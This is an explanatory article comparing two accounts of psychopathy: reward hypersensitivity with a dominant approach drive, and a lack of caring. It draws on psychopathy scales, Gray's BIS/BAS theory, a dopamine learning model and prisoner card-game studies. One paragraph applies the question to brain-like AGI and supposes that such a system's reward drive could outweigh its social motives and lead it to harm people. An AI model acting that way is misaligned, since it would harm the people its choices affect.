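# Reward hypersensitivity and a dominant approach drive as an explanation of psychopathic behavior

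## Psychopathy, its traits, and the two explanations compared here

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behavior. Everyone falls somewhere on a scale of psychopathy, and "psychopath" is shorthand for someone near the top. *Psychopathy* (2021), a review in *Nature Reviews Disease Primers*, puts the prevalence at about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners.

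Most explanations of psychopathy start from something that psychopathic people lack, such as empathy, guilt or fear. A rival explanation is that their brains respond unusually strongly to rewards and to signals that a reward is coming (reward hypersensitivity), and that their motivation to pursue the reward (the approach drive) is correspondingly strong. When that drive outweighs concern for others and fear of punishment (approach dominance), they hurt other people, even those they care about to some extent.

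Choosing between these explanations is harder than it sounds, partly because the standard psychopathy scales mix traits that the two explanations treat quite differently.

### What the word covers

Modern descriptions of psychopathy go back to *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. His patients seemed charming, confident and sane, but they lied, planned nothing and showed neither remorse nor love. Cleckley did not think them especially cruel. According to Noba's *Psychopathy*, a chapter in an online textbook, the harm in his case histories was mostly nonphysical and came from impulsive self-centeredness, and some of the people he described worked as doctors or professors. William and Joan McCord's 1964 description was harsher and emphasized guiltlessness and "lovelessness" above other traits.

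Both explanations have precursors in this older literature. The McCords' psychopath cannot form lasting bonds, but is also highly impulsive and driven by desires that leave no room for planning. In 1948 the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman, quoted at length in *Clarifying Conceptions Underlying Adult Psychopathy Measures* (Kennealy, Skeem and Lilienfeld, 2020), wrote of people with virtually no conscience or generous emotion in whom "purely egoistic, uninhibited instinctive trends" predominate. Karpman described both a deficit and an excess, but did not say which of them explains the behavior.

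Antisocial personality disorder is a separate diagnosis from psychopathy, although the American diagnostic manual (the DSM) has treated the two names as equivalent. Clinicians diagnose antisocial personality disorder mainly from conduct: fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then rule-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adult life. Psychopathy depends much more on personality. *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (Berg, Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that the antisocial diagnosis is two to three times as common as psychopathy in prisons. In *A prospective, longitudinal, study of men with borderline personality disorder*, only 12% of the 49 men who had antisocial but not borderline personality disorder scored high enough to count as psychopathic.

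Psychopathy is also not the same as criminality. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* pooled earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of .28 between psychopathy and measures such as violent reoffending and self-reported aggression. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one; .28 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people on these measures. Berg and colleagues point out that most psychopathic people have no history of serious physical aggression.

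Some scholars doubt that the concept of psychopathy refers to anything real. In *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Cooperman (2026) reports Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen's argument that nearly every claim about psychopathy has failed in testing, including the claim that people diagnosed with it do worse in empathy experiments.

### Two instruments that only partly agree

Prisons and courts usually assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. The usual cut-off is 30 out of 40, though *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity* notes a proposal to use 25 in Europe.

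Eight of the items form Factor 1, which covers the affective-interpersonal traits: callousness, lack of guilt, shallow emotion, charm and manipulation. Ten form Factor 2, which covers the impulsive-antisocial traits: impulsiveness, rule-breaking, aggression and sensation-seeking. The other two belong to neither factor. These counts come from *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*. The factors correlate at about .5, so people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, with many exceptions.

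Full marks on Factor 2 and the two unattached items add up to only 24 points, so anyone who scores 30 or more has at least six points from Factor 1. Someone with full marks on Factor 1 and the unattached items still needs ten points from Factor 2 to reach 30. "Psychopaths" and other prisoners therefore tend to differ on both factors, and researchers need the separate factor scores to find out which one is associated with a strong response to reward.

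Even the separate scores reflect more than the traits they are meant to measure. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* notes that Factor 2 does not measure impulsivity alone, since it also includes life history such as juvenile delinquency. Factor 1 has a worse problem because, as Kennealy and colleagues explain, raters may infer callousness from an offender's crimes. If a man robs a friend, the robbery can raise his callousness score whether he was indifferent to the friend or acted despite real affection, and the comparison here depends on telling those two cases apart.

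The Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) avoids this problem by leaving crime out. Scott Lilienfeld and Brian Andrews designed the questionnaire for people outside prison. In its revised version, people rate 154 statements from false to true. Seven of its eight subscales group into two dimensions. Fearless dominance combines social confidence, fearlessness and immunity to stress. Impulsive antisociality, often called self-centered impulsivity, combines egocentric manipulation, blaming others, carefree lack of planning and rebelliousness. The eighth subscale, Coldheartedness, measures callousness. It fits neither dimension, and researchers often drop it.

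Impulsive antisociality matches Factor 2 fairly well, but fearless dominance matches Factor 1 poorly. Miller and Lynam (2011), in *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, combined 61 samples and found that impulsive antisociality correlates at .56 with the Factor 2 scores of other psychopathy scales, while fearless dominance correlates at .23 with their Factor 1 scores. Fearless dominance is almost uncorrelated with low empathy (−.09) and with impulsive antisociality (.05), whereas the two PCL-R factors are correlated with each other. Defenders of the inventory reply that the pattern of relations with other variables is what matters, and that the match is closer there. Kennealy and colleagues cite a study in which the profile of fearless dominance resembled that of Factor 1 fairly well, and the profile of impulsive antisociality resembled that of Factor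 2 very closely.

Impulsive antisociality also includes some traits that the PCL-R puts under Factor 1. One of its statements, quoted in *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits*, is "If I really want to, I can persuade most people of almost anything". This describes manipulation rather than impulsiveness, which helps to explain why impulsive antisociality correlates more strongly with other scales' Factor 1 (.38) than fearless dominance does.

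This affects how to interpret the 2010 Vanderbilt University study of dopamine and psychopathic traits, which used the PPI. If a brain response is associated with impulsive antisociality but not with fearless dominance, it has little to do with boldness. It may still be related to callousness, because the subscale that measures callousness most directly is not part of either dimension.

Christopher Patrick and colleagues proposed a scheme to sort out the overlap, with three components: boldness (dominance, resilience and venturesomeness), meanness (lack of empathy, contempt and exploitation) and disinhibition (impulsiveness, weak restraint and hostility). In their scheme, a psychopathic person is high in disinhibition and also in boldness, meanness or both.

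| Traits | PCL-R | PPI | Patrick's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective-interpersonal | Factor 1 | Coldheartedness, plus the manipulation items in impulsive antisociality | Mostly meanness |
| Impulsive-antisocial | Factor 2 | Impulsive antisociality | Disinhibition |
| Fearlessness and poise | Little direct coverage | Fearless dominance | Boldness |

High scorers may also be of more than one kind. Clinicians have long distinguished a cold, fearless "primary" type from an impulsive, anxious and aggressive "secondary" type. Karpman thought the secondary type was treatable because "the basic foundation is already there". When Kennealy and colleagues compared seven historical conceptions of psychopathy with data from 1,281 offenders, total scores on the PCL-R, the field's standard instrument, fitted Karpman's secondary type best. High totals may therefore describe impulsive, emotionally disturbed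 people better than they describe the popular image of a cold predator. This gives mild support to the reward explanation, which leaves the capacity to care intact, although Karpman himself blamed disturbed emotion and a troubled childhood rather than excessive sensitivity to reward.

### Dopamine, and wanting without enjoying

The excess-drive explanation is partly a claim about a brain circuit that uses dopamine, a chemical messenger. Cells in the midbrain send dopamine to the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. The most relevant part here is the nucleus accumbens, which is in the lower, or ventral, striatum and responds when a person expects a reward. *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* describes the ventral striatum as the hub of the reward network, with inputs from the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and from frontal areas of the cortex.

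Dopamine affects how much animals and people want a reward more than how much they enjoy it, so its popular reputation as the pleasure chemical is out of date. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues, like most of their field, believed until the late 1980s that dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Their own experiments on rats changed their minds. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with extra dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it, but their reactions to the taste do not reliably show more enjoyment. Blocking dopamine makes them less willing to work for it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarizes experiments in which people given drugs that block dopamine receptors reported less desire for more food or cocaine, but their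 ratings of its pleasure did not change.

Researchers distinguish wanting, the pull toward a reward, from liking, the enjoyment of it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting to reward anticipation, the period before a reward arrives, and liking to the period after it arrives. Wanting in this sense need not be conscious or involve a plan.

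A person with a hypersensitive dopamine response might therefore chase money, sex or drugs harder than other people without getting more pleasure from them. However, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting and liking usually go together and diverge mainly when something interferes with dopamine, as stimulant addiction does. A strong dopamine response alone does not show whether they diverge in psychopathic people.

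### Two ways to rob a friend

Suppose a man finds out that his friend keeps the rent money in a kitchen drawer, and he takes it.

According to the missing-caring account, he takes the rent because his friend's distress and his friend's opinion of him do little or nothing to deter him. His desire for money may be ordinary, since an ordinary desire is enough when so little opposes it. He pockets the rent much as anyone might pick up a coin from the pavement. He understands that stealing is wrong. Berg and colleagues quote a summary of the research on moral reasoning, according to which psychopaths "know the difference between right and wrong but don't care".

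According to the excess-drive account, he likes his friend, would hate to see him evicted, and might lend him money on another day. But once he knows about the drawer, he wants the cash so much that a normal amount of concern for his friend doesn't stop him. He may feel wretched the next morning and do the same thing again a month later.

The theft looks identical in both cases, so criminal records are poor evidence of which explanation is right. When there is nothing to gain, the man with the excessive drive should treat his friend about as well as anyone would, while the man without concern should be indifferent. Real people may combine weak concern with a strong drive. Other theories include that psychopathic people feel too little fear, and that their attention fixes on a reward so that they miss everything else.

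The distinction interests people who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, and especially about brain-like AGI, which would learn roughly as a human brain does under a built-in reward function. Steven Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that such a system would by default lack the human drive for other people's approval, and he uses sociopaths as a partial human comparison. But if the excess-drive account is right about people, giving a machine social motives might not be enough, because a stronger drive could outweigh them.

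### How much the excess-drive account claims

Claims about reward hypersensitivity vary widely in strength, and people often treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

In the modest version, excess drive contributes to the behavior. This is compatible with a lack of caring, since a man who feels nothing for his friend will rob him more often if he also craves money. To support this version, researchers need to show that a stronger response to reward leads to more antisocial behavior, other things being equal.

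In a bolder, dimensional version, excess drive explains the impulsive-antisocial traits, and something else causes callousness. If this version is true, the response to reward should correlate with Factor 2 or impulsive antisociality, even after researchers control for the affective-interpersonal traits that often accompany them. The missing-caring account could still be correct about Factor 1.

The full version of the explanation holds that excess drive explains psychopathy while caring stays intact. Scans of the reward system cannot establish this alone, because the claim is also about caring, which researchers would have to measure too. The explanation must also account for callousness and lack of guilt, which are part of the definition of psychopathy. A defender could say that those six or more points from Factor 1 reflect what the drive made a person do, not what the person feels, and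 the PCL-R's scoring rules leave some room for that interpretation. High scores on Coldheartedness are harder to explain this way because they come from self-report, and a man who robs his friends despite caring about them has no obvious reason to report that he is indifferent to other people's feelings.

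## How a strong approach drive could produce harm, in theory

The excess-drive account grew out of a theory of animal learning. Jeffrey Gray, a British psychologist who studied how anti-anxiety drugs change the behavior of rats, proposed that one brain system drives the pursuit of rewards and another restrains behavior under threat of punishment. Later theorists could so explain psychopathic behavior as either too much pursuit of rewards or too little restraint. Versions of both explanations were published in 1980, and they predict such similar behavior that it is still unclear which is right.

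### Gray's two systems

Gray called the two systems the behavioral activation system (BAS) and the behavioral inhibition system (BIS). The BAS responds to signs that a reward is available and drives the animal to pursue it. The BIS responds to signs of punishment, or of an expected reward failing to arrive, and interrupts what the animal is doing. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997), in *Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance*, describe a version of the model in which each system suppresses the other. Both also feed a general arousal system, which adds vigor to whatever the animal does next, so a threat that fails to stop the animal can speed it up.

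Psychologists who use the model distinguish two kinds of avoidance. Passive avoidance means holding back from an act because it leads to punishment, as when a rat stops pressing a lever that has begun to deliver shocks. Active avoidance means doing something to prevent punishment, such as jumping to the safe side of a cage. Gray assigned passive avoidance to the BIS and active avoidance to the BAS, because safety attracts an animal much as food does. Theorists of psychopathy focused mostly on passive avoidance. Psychopathic people seemed bad at it, since they repeat acts that have already had serious consequences for them.

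The theory also came to cover personality. Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, explain that people differ in the long-run sensitivity of each system, and that a fearful person behaves as though a threat were closer than it would seem to a less fearful person. By the same reasoning, someone with a sensitive BAS should behave as though a reward were bigger or nearer than it is.

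### Weak inhibition, strong approach, or neither

The psychologist Don Fowles attributed psychopathy to weak inhibition. His 1980 account, which *Arousal, Gray's theory of anxiety, and the etiology of psychopathy* (2024) revisits, linked each of Gray's systems to a bodily response. He proposed that threats act through the BIS to make the skin sweat slightly, which raises its electrical conductance, and that the prospect of reward acts through the BAS to raise heart rate. When psychopathic people waited for something unpleasant, their skin conductance rose less than other people's, but their heart rate responded normally. Fowles concluded that they had a weak BIS and an ordinary BAS.

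Little evidence supported the second half of that conclusion. As late as 1997, Arnett and colleagues could find no published study that had measured the approach system of psychopathic people on its own, by offering rewards with no prospect of punishment. Gray did not accept Fowles's idea, according to Dickison and colleagues, and by 1987 he was suggesting that antisocial people might have an oversensitive BAS.

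The other 1980 proposal came from two graduate students, Ethan Gorenstein and Joseph Newman. In *Disinhibitory psychopathology* (1980), they argued that damage to the septum, a small region near the middle of the brain, produces a syndrome in rats that could serve as a model for psychopathy, hyperactivity, alcoholism and several other human problems. Punishment does less to deter these rats from an act that used to earn them food. They also have trouble holding still when they must do so to get food.

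Arnett and colleagues derive the "strong-BAS" model of psychopathy from this work. It holds that psychopathic people notice punishment as well as anyone but carry on because they overreact to signs of reward. The rat results support this only in part. A rat that merely wanted food more than other rats do should be willing to sit still to get it. The damaged rats seem more like animals that cannot stop, and the septum is part of the circuitry that researchers think stops behavior.

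Newman's own theory moved in that direction. *Reflectivity and learning from aversive events* (1993) restates the 1980 proposal as "poorly modulated responding for reward" and adds a psychological mechanism, which psychologists call response modulation. On this view, psychopathic people respond normally to rewards and punishments in most situations. But once they have settled into pursuing something, they fail to pause and take in a sign that they should stop. The theory attributes this to a difficulty in switching attention, so their appetite for reward may be ordinary.

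Arnett and colleagues set out what each of the three explanations predicts about psychopathic people, compared with other prisoners, in a task that starts with rewards alone and then adds the risk of punishment:

| Measure | Weak inhibition | Strong approach | Poor response modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and heart rate with only rewards on offer | Ordinary | Raised | Ordinary |
| Skin conductance when a punishment signal appears | Reduced | Ordinary | Ordinary |
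| Speed just after the punishment signal | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| Punished errors | More | More | More |

The bottom two rows describe the behavior to be explained, and all three explanations predict it equally well. The explanations differ only in the top two rows, and testing those predictions requires either a situation without threat or a physiological measurement. A psychopathic person's failure to learn from punishment, however dramatic, therefore does not favor a strong approach drive over the other two explanations.

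Herbert Quay applied the idea to children with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently fight, steal, lie or otherwise violate the rights of others. Psychiatrists once used the term "undersocialized aggressive" for those who were violent and formed few real attachments. *The psychobiology of undersocialized aggressive conduct disorder* (Quay, 1993), the closest precursor to the idea of approach dominance, described the condition as a dominance of the reward system over the BIS.

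However, a reward system can dominate either because it is strong or because the BIS is weak. Quay's evidence included children who kept responding for rewards when they should have stopped, which either imbalance could cause. It also included weak skin conductance responses, which Fowles treated as a sign of a weak BIS. So reward dominance, as Quay described it in 1993, does not require an unusual appetite for reward, although his 1988 version made the stronger claim that these children had an overactive BAS. *Autonomic responsivity in psychopaths*, a review built on the work of Gray and Fowles, likewise concluded that there was a "motivational imbalance".

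There is some doubt whether Gray's systems, as he defined them in the brain, have much to do with psychopathy. Dickison and colleagues recorded brain waves from 231 New Zealanders recruited through advertisements for people with features such as criminal convictions, impulsiveness and a talent for conning others. Questionnaire scores for approach and inhibition correlated with psychopathic traits much as expected. The brain-wave measures of the same systems did not correlate significantly with any of four psychopathy factors, and in exploratory follow-up analyses the more disinhibited people showed, if anything, a weaker response to reward. Brain waves measure these systems only indirectly, so the results do not refute a link, but they are a reason to use "BAS" and "BIS" as names for two functions and to look elsewhere for the brain mechanisms behind them.

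### How dopamine could tip the balance

Gray's model does not explain how an approach system might become too strong. One possible explanation is dopamine-driven wanting, which researchers also call incentive salience. If a man had a strong dopamine response, seeing his friend's kitchen drawer would give him an unusually strong urge to open it.

Incentive salience explains the pull of the money, but the man's decision also depends on what he expects the theft to cost. Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, published a mathematical model in 2014 that includes both. For each possible action, the model keeps one running score of the case for it, G (for "go"), and another of the case against it, N (for "no-go"). After each outcome the model computes a prediction error, δ, which is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse, and then updates both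 scores:

G(new) = G + αG · G · δ

N(new) = N − αN · N · δ

Here αG and αN are learning rates. A pleasant surprise raises G and lowers N, and an unpleasant one does the reverse. Because each change is proportional to the score itself, G comes to distinguish best among good options and N among bad ones. When the time comes to choose, the model combines the two scores:

Act = βG · G − βN · N

An action with a higher Act value is more likely to be chosen. Its probability is e raised to its Act value, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every available action. The two β weights determine how much the benefits and costs count at that moment.

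Dopamine changes the β weights. Some cells in the striatum promote actions and others suppress them. Dopamine excites the promoting cells through D1 receptors and inhibits the suppressing cells through D2 receptors. More dopamine at the moment of choice therefore raises βG and lowers βN, so the person gives more weight to benefits and less to drawbacks, despite having learned nothing new about either.

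In an example with invented numbers, stealing has a G of 2 and an N of 2.5, and leaving the money alone has a 1 for both. With both β weights at 1, stealing has an Act value of −0.5 and leaving has 0, so the probability of stealing is 38%. If extra dopamine raises βG to 1.3 and lowers βN to 0.7, the values become 0.85 and 0.6, and the probability rises to 56%. If both β weights double instead, it falls to 27%, because the model then selects the higher-valued option, leaving the money, more consistently. The increase in stealing in this example therefore comes from the shift in weight toward benefits, not from a generally more reactive brain.

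The model also makes strong approach hard to distinguish from weak inhibition, because a rise in dopamine produces both. The same rise can impair learning from bad outcomes. An unpleasant surprise normally causes a brief dip in dopamine, but when the background level is high, the cells that should detect the dip may miss it. Collins and Frank call impaired learning from negative outcomes perhaps the most robust effect of raising dopamine in human studies. On a test of passive avoidance, a person with too much dopamine might therefore look exactly like someone with a weak BIS.

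*Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) reviews a large body of animal and human evidence for this picture. In one experiment, levodopa, a drug that increases dopamine release, made people gamble more when they stood to gain but not when they stood to lose. In an updated version of the model, dopamine also rises when recent choices have paid off well, so the same agent takes more risks when rewards are plentiful and fewer when they are scarce. If psychopathic people work like this, their excessive drive might vary over time, and someone who is considerate in an uneventful week might become ruthless during a run of successes.

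Collins and Frank built this model to account for learning, effort and movement. Applying it to psychopathy is an extrapolation, because it assumes that the brain counts a friend's eviction among the costs in N. If it does, extra dopamine would weaken the man's concern for his friend at the moment of choice without changing what he has learned about his friend's feelings, which is very close to what the excess-drive account claims. But concern for others may depend on other circuits, in which case dopamine might hardly affect it.

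The anatomy is also an imperfect fit. Frank applies the competition between benefits and costs mainly to the dorsal (upper) striatum, but most reward research in psychopathy concentrates on the nucleus accumbens, which is in the ventral striatum. In the 2014 model, that region estimates how good a situation is and helps generate the prediction errors. Frank also links it to how signs of reward make ongoing action more vigorous, so a strong response there does not directly measure βG.

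Dopamine drugs do not always work by making rewards more attractive. Frank describes experiments on the D2 cells of rodents that changed how much effort deterred the animals without changing their sensitivity to reward. Evidence of unusual dopamine function in psychopathic people would therefore leave open whether they find rewards more attractive or are less deterred by effort.

### A worked example

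A simpler formula makes it easier to see what the rival explanations share. Suppose an agent commits an act whenever

aR − cH − pP > 0

where R is what the agent gains, H is the harm to others, and P is the punishment it expects. The weights a, c and p represent its appetite, its caring and its fear. This is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured such weights in psychopathic people.

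In the example of the friend's rent money, R = 10, H = 8 and P = 4. An ordinary man has all three weights at 1, so his total is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2 and he leaves the money. If his appetite rises by half, to a = 1.5, the total becomes 15 − 8 − 4 = +3 and he takes it, though he still gives full weight to the harm to his friend. He also takes it if his appetite stays ordinary but his caring drops to c = 0.3, which makes the total 10 − 2.4 − 4 = +3.6. Fowles's explanation gives the same result. With p = 0.3 and the other weights at 1, the total is 10 − 8 − 1.2 = +0.8.

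All three men steal, and they differ only when the situation changes. Suppose the drawer contains only a little cash, the friend needs it badly, and nobody will find out, so R = 3, H = 8 and P = 0. The man with the strong appetite gets 4.5 − 8 = −3.5 and leaves the money, while the man who cares little gets 3 − 2.4 = +0.6 and takes it. With these numbers, harming someone for a trivial gain suggests a lack of caring.

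If the first man's appetite were 3.5 instead, even the small sum would be worth 10.5 to him, which outweighs the harm of 8. A man with a strong enough appetite would ruin a friend for very little money, and an observer who saw only that choice would call him heartless.

### What choices can reveal

However, choices depend only on the ratios of the weights. Doubling all three doubles the total but doesn't change its sign, so the decision stays the same. A man with an appetite of 1.5 and ordinary caring and fear makes the same choices as a man with an ordinary appetite whose caring and fear have both fallen to two thirds. An observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of yes-or-no decisions. If choices are partly random, as in the Collins and Frank model, their consistency can indicate the overall size of the weights, but larger weights have the same effect on consistency as less randomness.

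Researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether psychopathic people want too much or care and fear too little by the same proportion, which limits the whole debate. To tell the two apart, they need other evidence, such as heart rate, speed of response, brain activity, or signs of distress at another person's pain.

Choices can still show which ratio is unusual. A strong appetite raises a relative to both c and p but doesn't change the ratio of caring to fear, while low caring doesn't change the ratio of appetite to fear. The useful situations are therefore those that remove one of the three terms. The table gives the totals for four cases, and the agent acts when the total is positive.

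| Situation | Ordinary | Strong appetite (a = 1.5) | Low caring (c = 0.3) | Low fear (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, serious harm, some risk (R = 10, H = 8, P = 4) | −2 | +3 | +3.6 | +0.8 |
| Small gain, serious harm, no risk (R = 3, H = 8, P = 0) | −5 | −3.5 | +0.6 | −5 |
| Large harmless prize, high risk (R = 10, H = 0, P = 12) | −2 | +3 | −2 | +6.4 |
| Harming someone to escape a penalty (R = 0, H = 8, P = −4) | −4 | −4 | +1.6 | −6.8 |

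Psychologists have put a lot of work into card games with cash prizes, partly because these games test the drive for reward in a setting where players can hurt only themselves. If psychopathic people pursue the money recklessly, a lack of concern for others cannot be the reason, although low fear could be. If they pursue it no harder than other people do, that is evidence against the excess-drive account.

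But such a game doesn't measure caring. The last row is the best case for that, because it offers no prize. Appetite therefore drops out of the formula, and the result holds however greedy the agent is. Gray, though, counted escape from punishment as a kind of reward. If he was right, a strong approach system might also exaggerate the relief of escaping a penalty.

Neither account explains gratuitous cruelty well. With R and P at zero, even the low-caring man's total is −2.4, so he does nothing. He would need some motive to act, though a tiny one, such as boredom, would be enough. Someone who goes out of his way to hurt people probably enjoys it. In that case his victims' suffering is part of R, and neither a large general appetite nor indifference describes him well.

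The order of events would help distinguish a response modulation problem from an excessive appetite for reward. An agent with a response modulation problem weighs everything normally if the harm is visible before the pursuit begins, but overlooks the harm if signs of it appear later. An excessive appetite should outweigh the harm in either case.

One practical limitation of the formula is that a and R always appear multiplied together, so it can give the same result for a man who is desperate for cash and a man with a hypersensitive reward system. Comparisons therefore have to involve people who need the prize about equally.

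People also find company, affection and approval rewarding. A reward system that overreacted to everything should make a person crave a friend's good opinion as much as the friend's money, so it is unclear why he would choose the money. A defender of the excess-drive account has to say either that the overreaction is stronger for money, sex, drugs and other immediate rewards, or that concern for others works mostly as a restraint, outside the reward system. Both are possible, but neither follows from reward hypersensitivity alone.

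### The opposite theory: too little reward

James Blair, a neuroscientist known for his work on psychopathy, has proposed that the brains of antisocial young people respond too weakly to reward. This is nearly the opposite of Quay's explanation, although the two theories cover overlapping groups of children.

In Blair's theory, weak reward signals can lead to harm because the brain also uses these signals to learn what its options are worth and to choose between them. A weak appetite alone would make a man less likely to steal. With a = 0.5 in the rent-money example, the total falls to 5 − 8 − 4 = −7. But weak signals also make it harder to tell which option is better. Suppose that waiting earns 10, grabbing something now earns 6, and the costs are equal. Under the choice rule in the Collins and Frank model, an agent with full-strength reward signals grabs about 2% of the time. If its signals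 have a quarter of the normal strength, the difference between the options shrinks from 4 to 1, and it grabs 27% of the time, even though it has no special craving for the quick reward.

White, Estrada Gonzalez and Moriarty (2022), in *Raging Hormones*, describe how poor choices lead to aggression through frustration. In their account, a young person whose brain registers rewards inaccurately makes bad predictions about what his actions will bring. The results keep disappointing him, and his frustration makes him more likely to lash out. This is reactive aggression, an angry response to a provocation or setback, rather than proactive aggression, which a person uses to get something. White and colleagues suggest that registering rewards inaccurately may also lead to more risk-taking and thrill-seeking. To an observer, this would look very much like an excessive approach drive.

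Frustration explains why a teenager punches a wall, or a classmate, after losing a game. It explains much less about the patient swindler, whose aggression, if he uses any, serves a purpose. Blair explains callousness separately, by a weak amygdala response to other people's fear and distress, which makes hurting them less unpleasant than it should be. His account of the most worrying young people therefore contains two deficits and no excess, and the second deficit, the weak response to distress, is a form of the missing-caring account.

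Some of the evidence in young people favors Blair. *The neurobiology of oppositional defiant disorder and conduct disorder* (2013) reviews two diagnoses that cover most seriously disruptive children. It lists weak nervous system responses to incentives, signs of low sensitivity to punishment, and weak responses to reward in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to represent value. *Reward Processing in Children With Disruptive Behavior Disorders and Callous-Unemotional Traits* reports a more mixed pattern, with a weak response in some disruptive youths when they anticipate a reward and a strong response in callous youths when they receive one.

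Both theories predict impulsive behavior, so learning should be more useful for telling them apart. On Blair's theory, antisocial people should be slow to learn which of two options is more rewarding, even when neither carries a penalty. On the excess-drive account, they should learn this at least as fast as other people and have trouble only when the more rewarding option starts to hurt them or somebody else. The triggers for aggression should also differ. A weak reward signal should lead to outbursts after a disappointment, whether or not the person can gain anything from them, while an excessive drive should lead to aggression against anyone who blocks the person from getting a reward.

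## Reward-seeking in laboratory tasks and questionnaires

Much of the behavioral evidence for a strong approach drive comes from games that prisoners play for small sums of money. The best known is a card game that Joseph Newman, Mark Patterson and David Kosson described in 1987. Psychopathic men kept playing long after they had begun to lose more often than they won. They may have done so because they were greedy, because they learned slowly from losing, or because they didn't notice that they were losing. Researchers are still trying to tell these explanations apart.

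### Playing on too long

In the card game, a computer deals cards one at a time from a stacked deck. A winning card earns the player a small sum and a losing card costs him the same amount. He can stop whenever he likes and keep what he has. Nine of the first ten cards win, then eight of the next ten, then seven, and so on until the last ten, which all lose.

A player does best by stopping after 40 or 50 cards. After 40 he has 30 wins and 10 losses, so he is 20 stakes ahead. The next ten cards break even, and from then on he loses more often than he wins. If he plays all 100, he ends up with 45 wins and 55 losses, or 10 stakes behind.

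Psychopathic prisoners played more cards than other prisoners and lost more money. The difference between the groups disappeared in a condition where the computer made everyone wait five seconds after each result before taking another card.

This is awkward for the excess-drive account, because a man who keeps playing out of a strong desire for money should still want it five seconds later. It fits Newman's response modulation theory better, since the pause gives him time to take in losses he would otherwise overlook. A defender of the excess-drive account could answer that dopamine-driven wanting comes in bursts when a sign of reward appears, and that a burst may fade during the wait. That is possible, but the number of cards played cannot confirm it.

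Slow learning could also keep a man playing. Moul, Robinson and Livesey (2021), in *Antisocial Learning*, propose that callous people base their expectations on an average of an unusually long run of past outcomes. In the card game, such a person would be late to notice that the odds had changed. Of the ten cards before card 60, 40% win, but of the 40 cards before it, 55% do. A player who goes by the last 40 still thinks the game favors him, so he plays on even with an ordinary appetite for money. Slow learning does not explain as easily how a five-second pause would help him.

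The effect may not extend to women. In *Response perseveration in psychopathic women*, Vitale and Newman (2001) gave the card game to 112 women in prison. Those with high psychopathy scores did not keep playing longer than the others.

### Errors when there is nothing to win

If a strong appetite for reward makes psychopathic offenders respond when they should hold back, the problem should go away when there is no reward to pursue. Newman and Kosson tested this in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986). Sixty white male prisoners saw a series of numbers and learned by trial and error when to respond and when to hold back. In one condition, responding to a good number won money and responding to a bad number lost it. In the other, the men could not win anything, and they lost money by responding to a bad number or by failing to respond to a good one.

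Psychopathic prisoners responded more often than other prisoners to numbers that lost them money, but only when they could also win money. When they only had to avoid losses, they did as well as the other prisoners. This counts against the idea that they are insensitive to punishment. Older studies had found that psychopathic people are poor at learning to avoid electric shocks, but Arnett and colleagues point out that some of those studies compared prisoners with people outside prison, so the difference may have come from criminality in general.

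The result fits a strong approach drive and poor response modulation about equally well. Arnett and colleagues ran an experiment in 1997 to distinguish between these explanations, beginning with rewards alone.

They tested 29 psychopathic prisoners and 29 others. Each man sat in front of a semicircle of buttons and pressed whichever one had a green light above it, as fast as he could. In the first minute of each of four rounds, he could only win money, earning 5 cents for every five fast presses. Then a red warning light came on at the center, and for the next minute some of the green lights turned red just before he reached them. Pressing a button under a red light cost him 25 cents.

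The main comparison included only men with low anxiety scores, 13 psychopathic and 19 not. Cleckley and many later theorists thought psychopaths were not anxious, and Smith, Arnett and Newman (1992), in *Neuropsychological differentiation*, note that anxiety had affected results in earlier studies of passive avoidance and delayed gratification.

In the reward-only minutes, the psychopathic men sped up more from round to round than the others did. They did not speed up in the same way when they risked punishment, so the change seems specific to reward. Their hearts also beat slightly faster, at 94 beats a minute against 91, but this difference was not statistically significant. This is the most direct behavioral evidence for a strong approach drive in psychopathic adults, but it comes from 13 men.

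When the warning light came on, these men sped up more than the other unanxious prisoners. But the gap was widest in the first round, before their stronger response to reward had appeared, so the stronger response can't explain the gap. Arnett and colleagues concluded that already pursuing a reward was enough to make the men speed up, as the response modulation theory predicts.

Speeding up also did the psychopathic men no harm. They pressed an average of 3.8 red buttons, not significantly different from the comparison group's 4.8, although every theory of psychopathy being tested had predicted that they would press more. The researchers suggest that the first red button came at least five seconds after the warning light, by which time the men may have recovered. If so, the delay built into the game made a pause imposed by the experimenter unnecessary.

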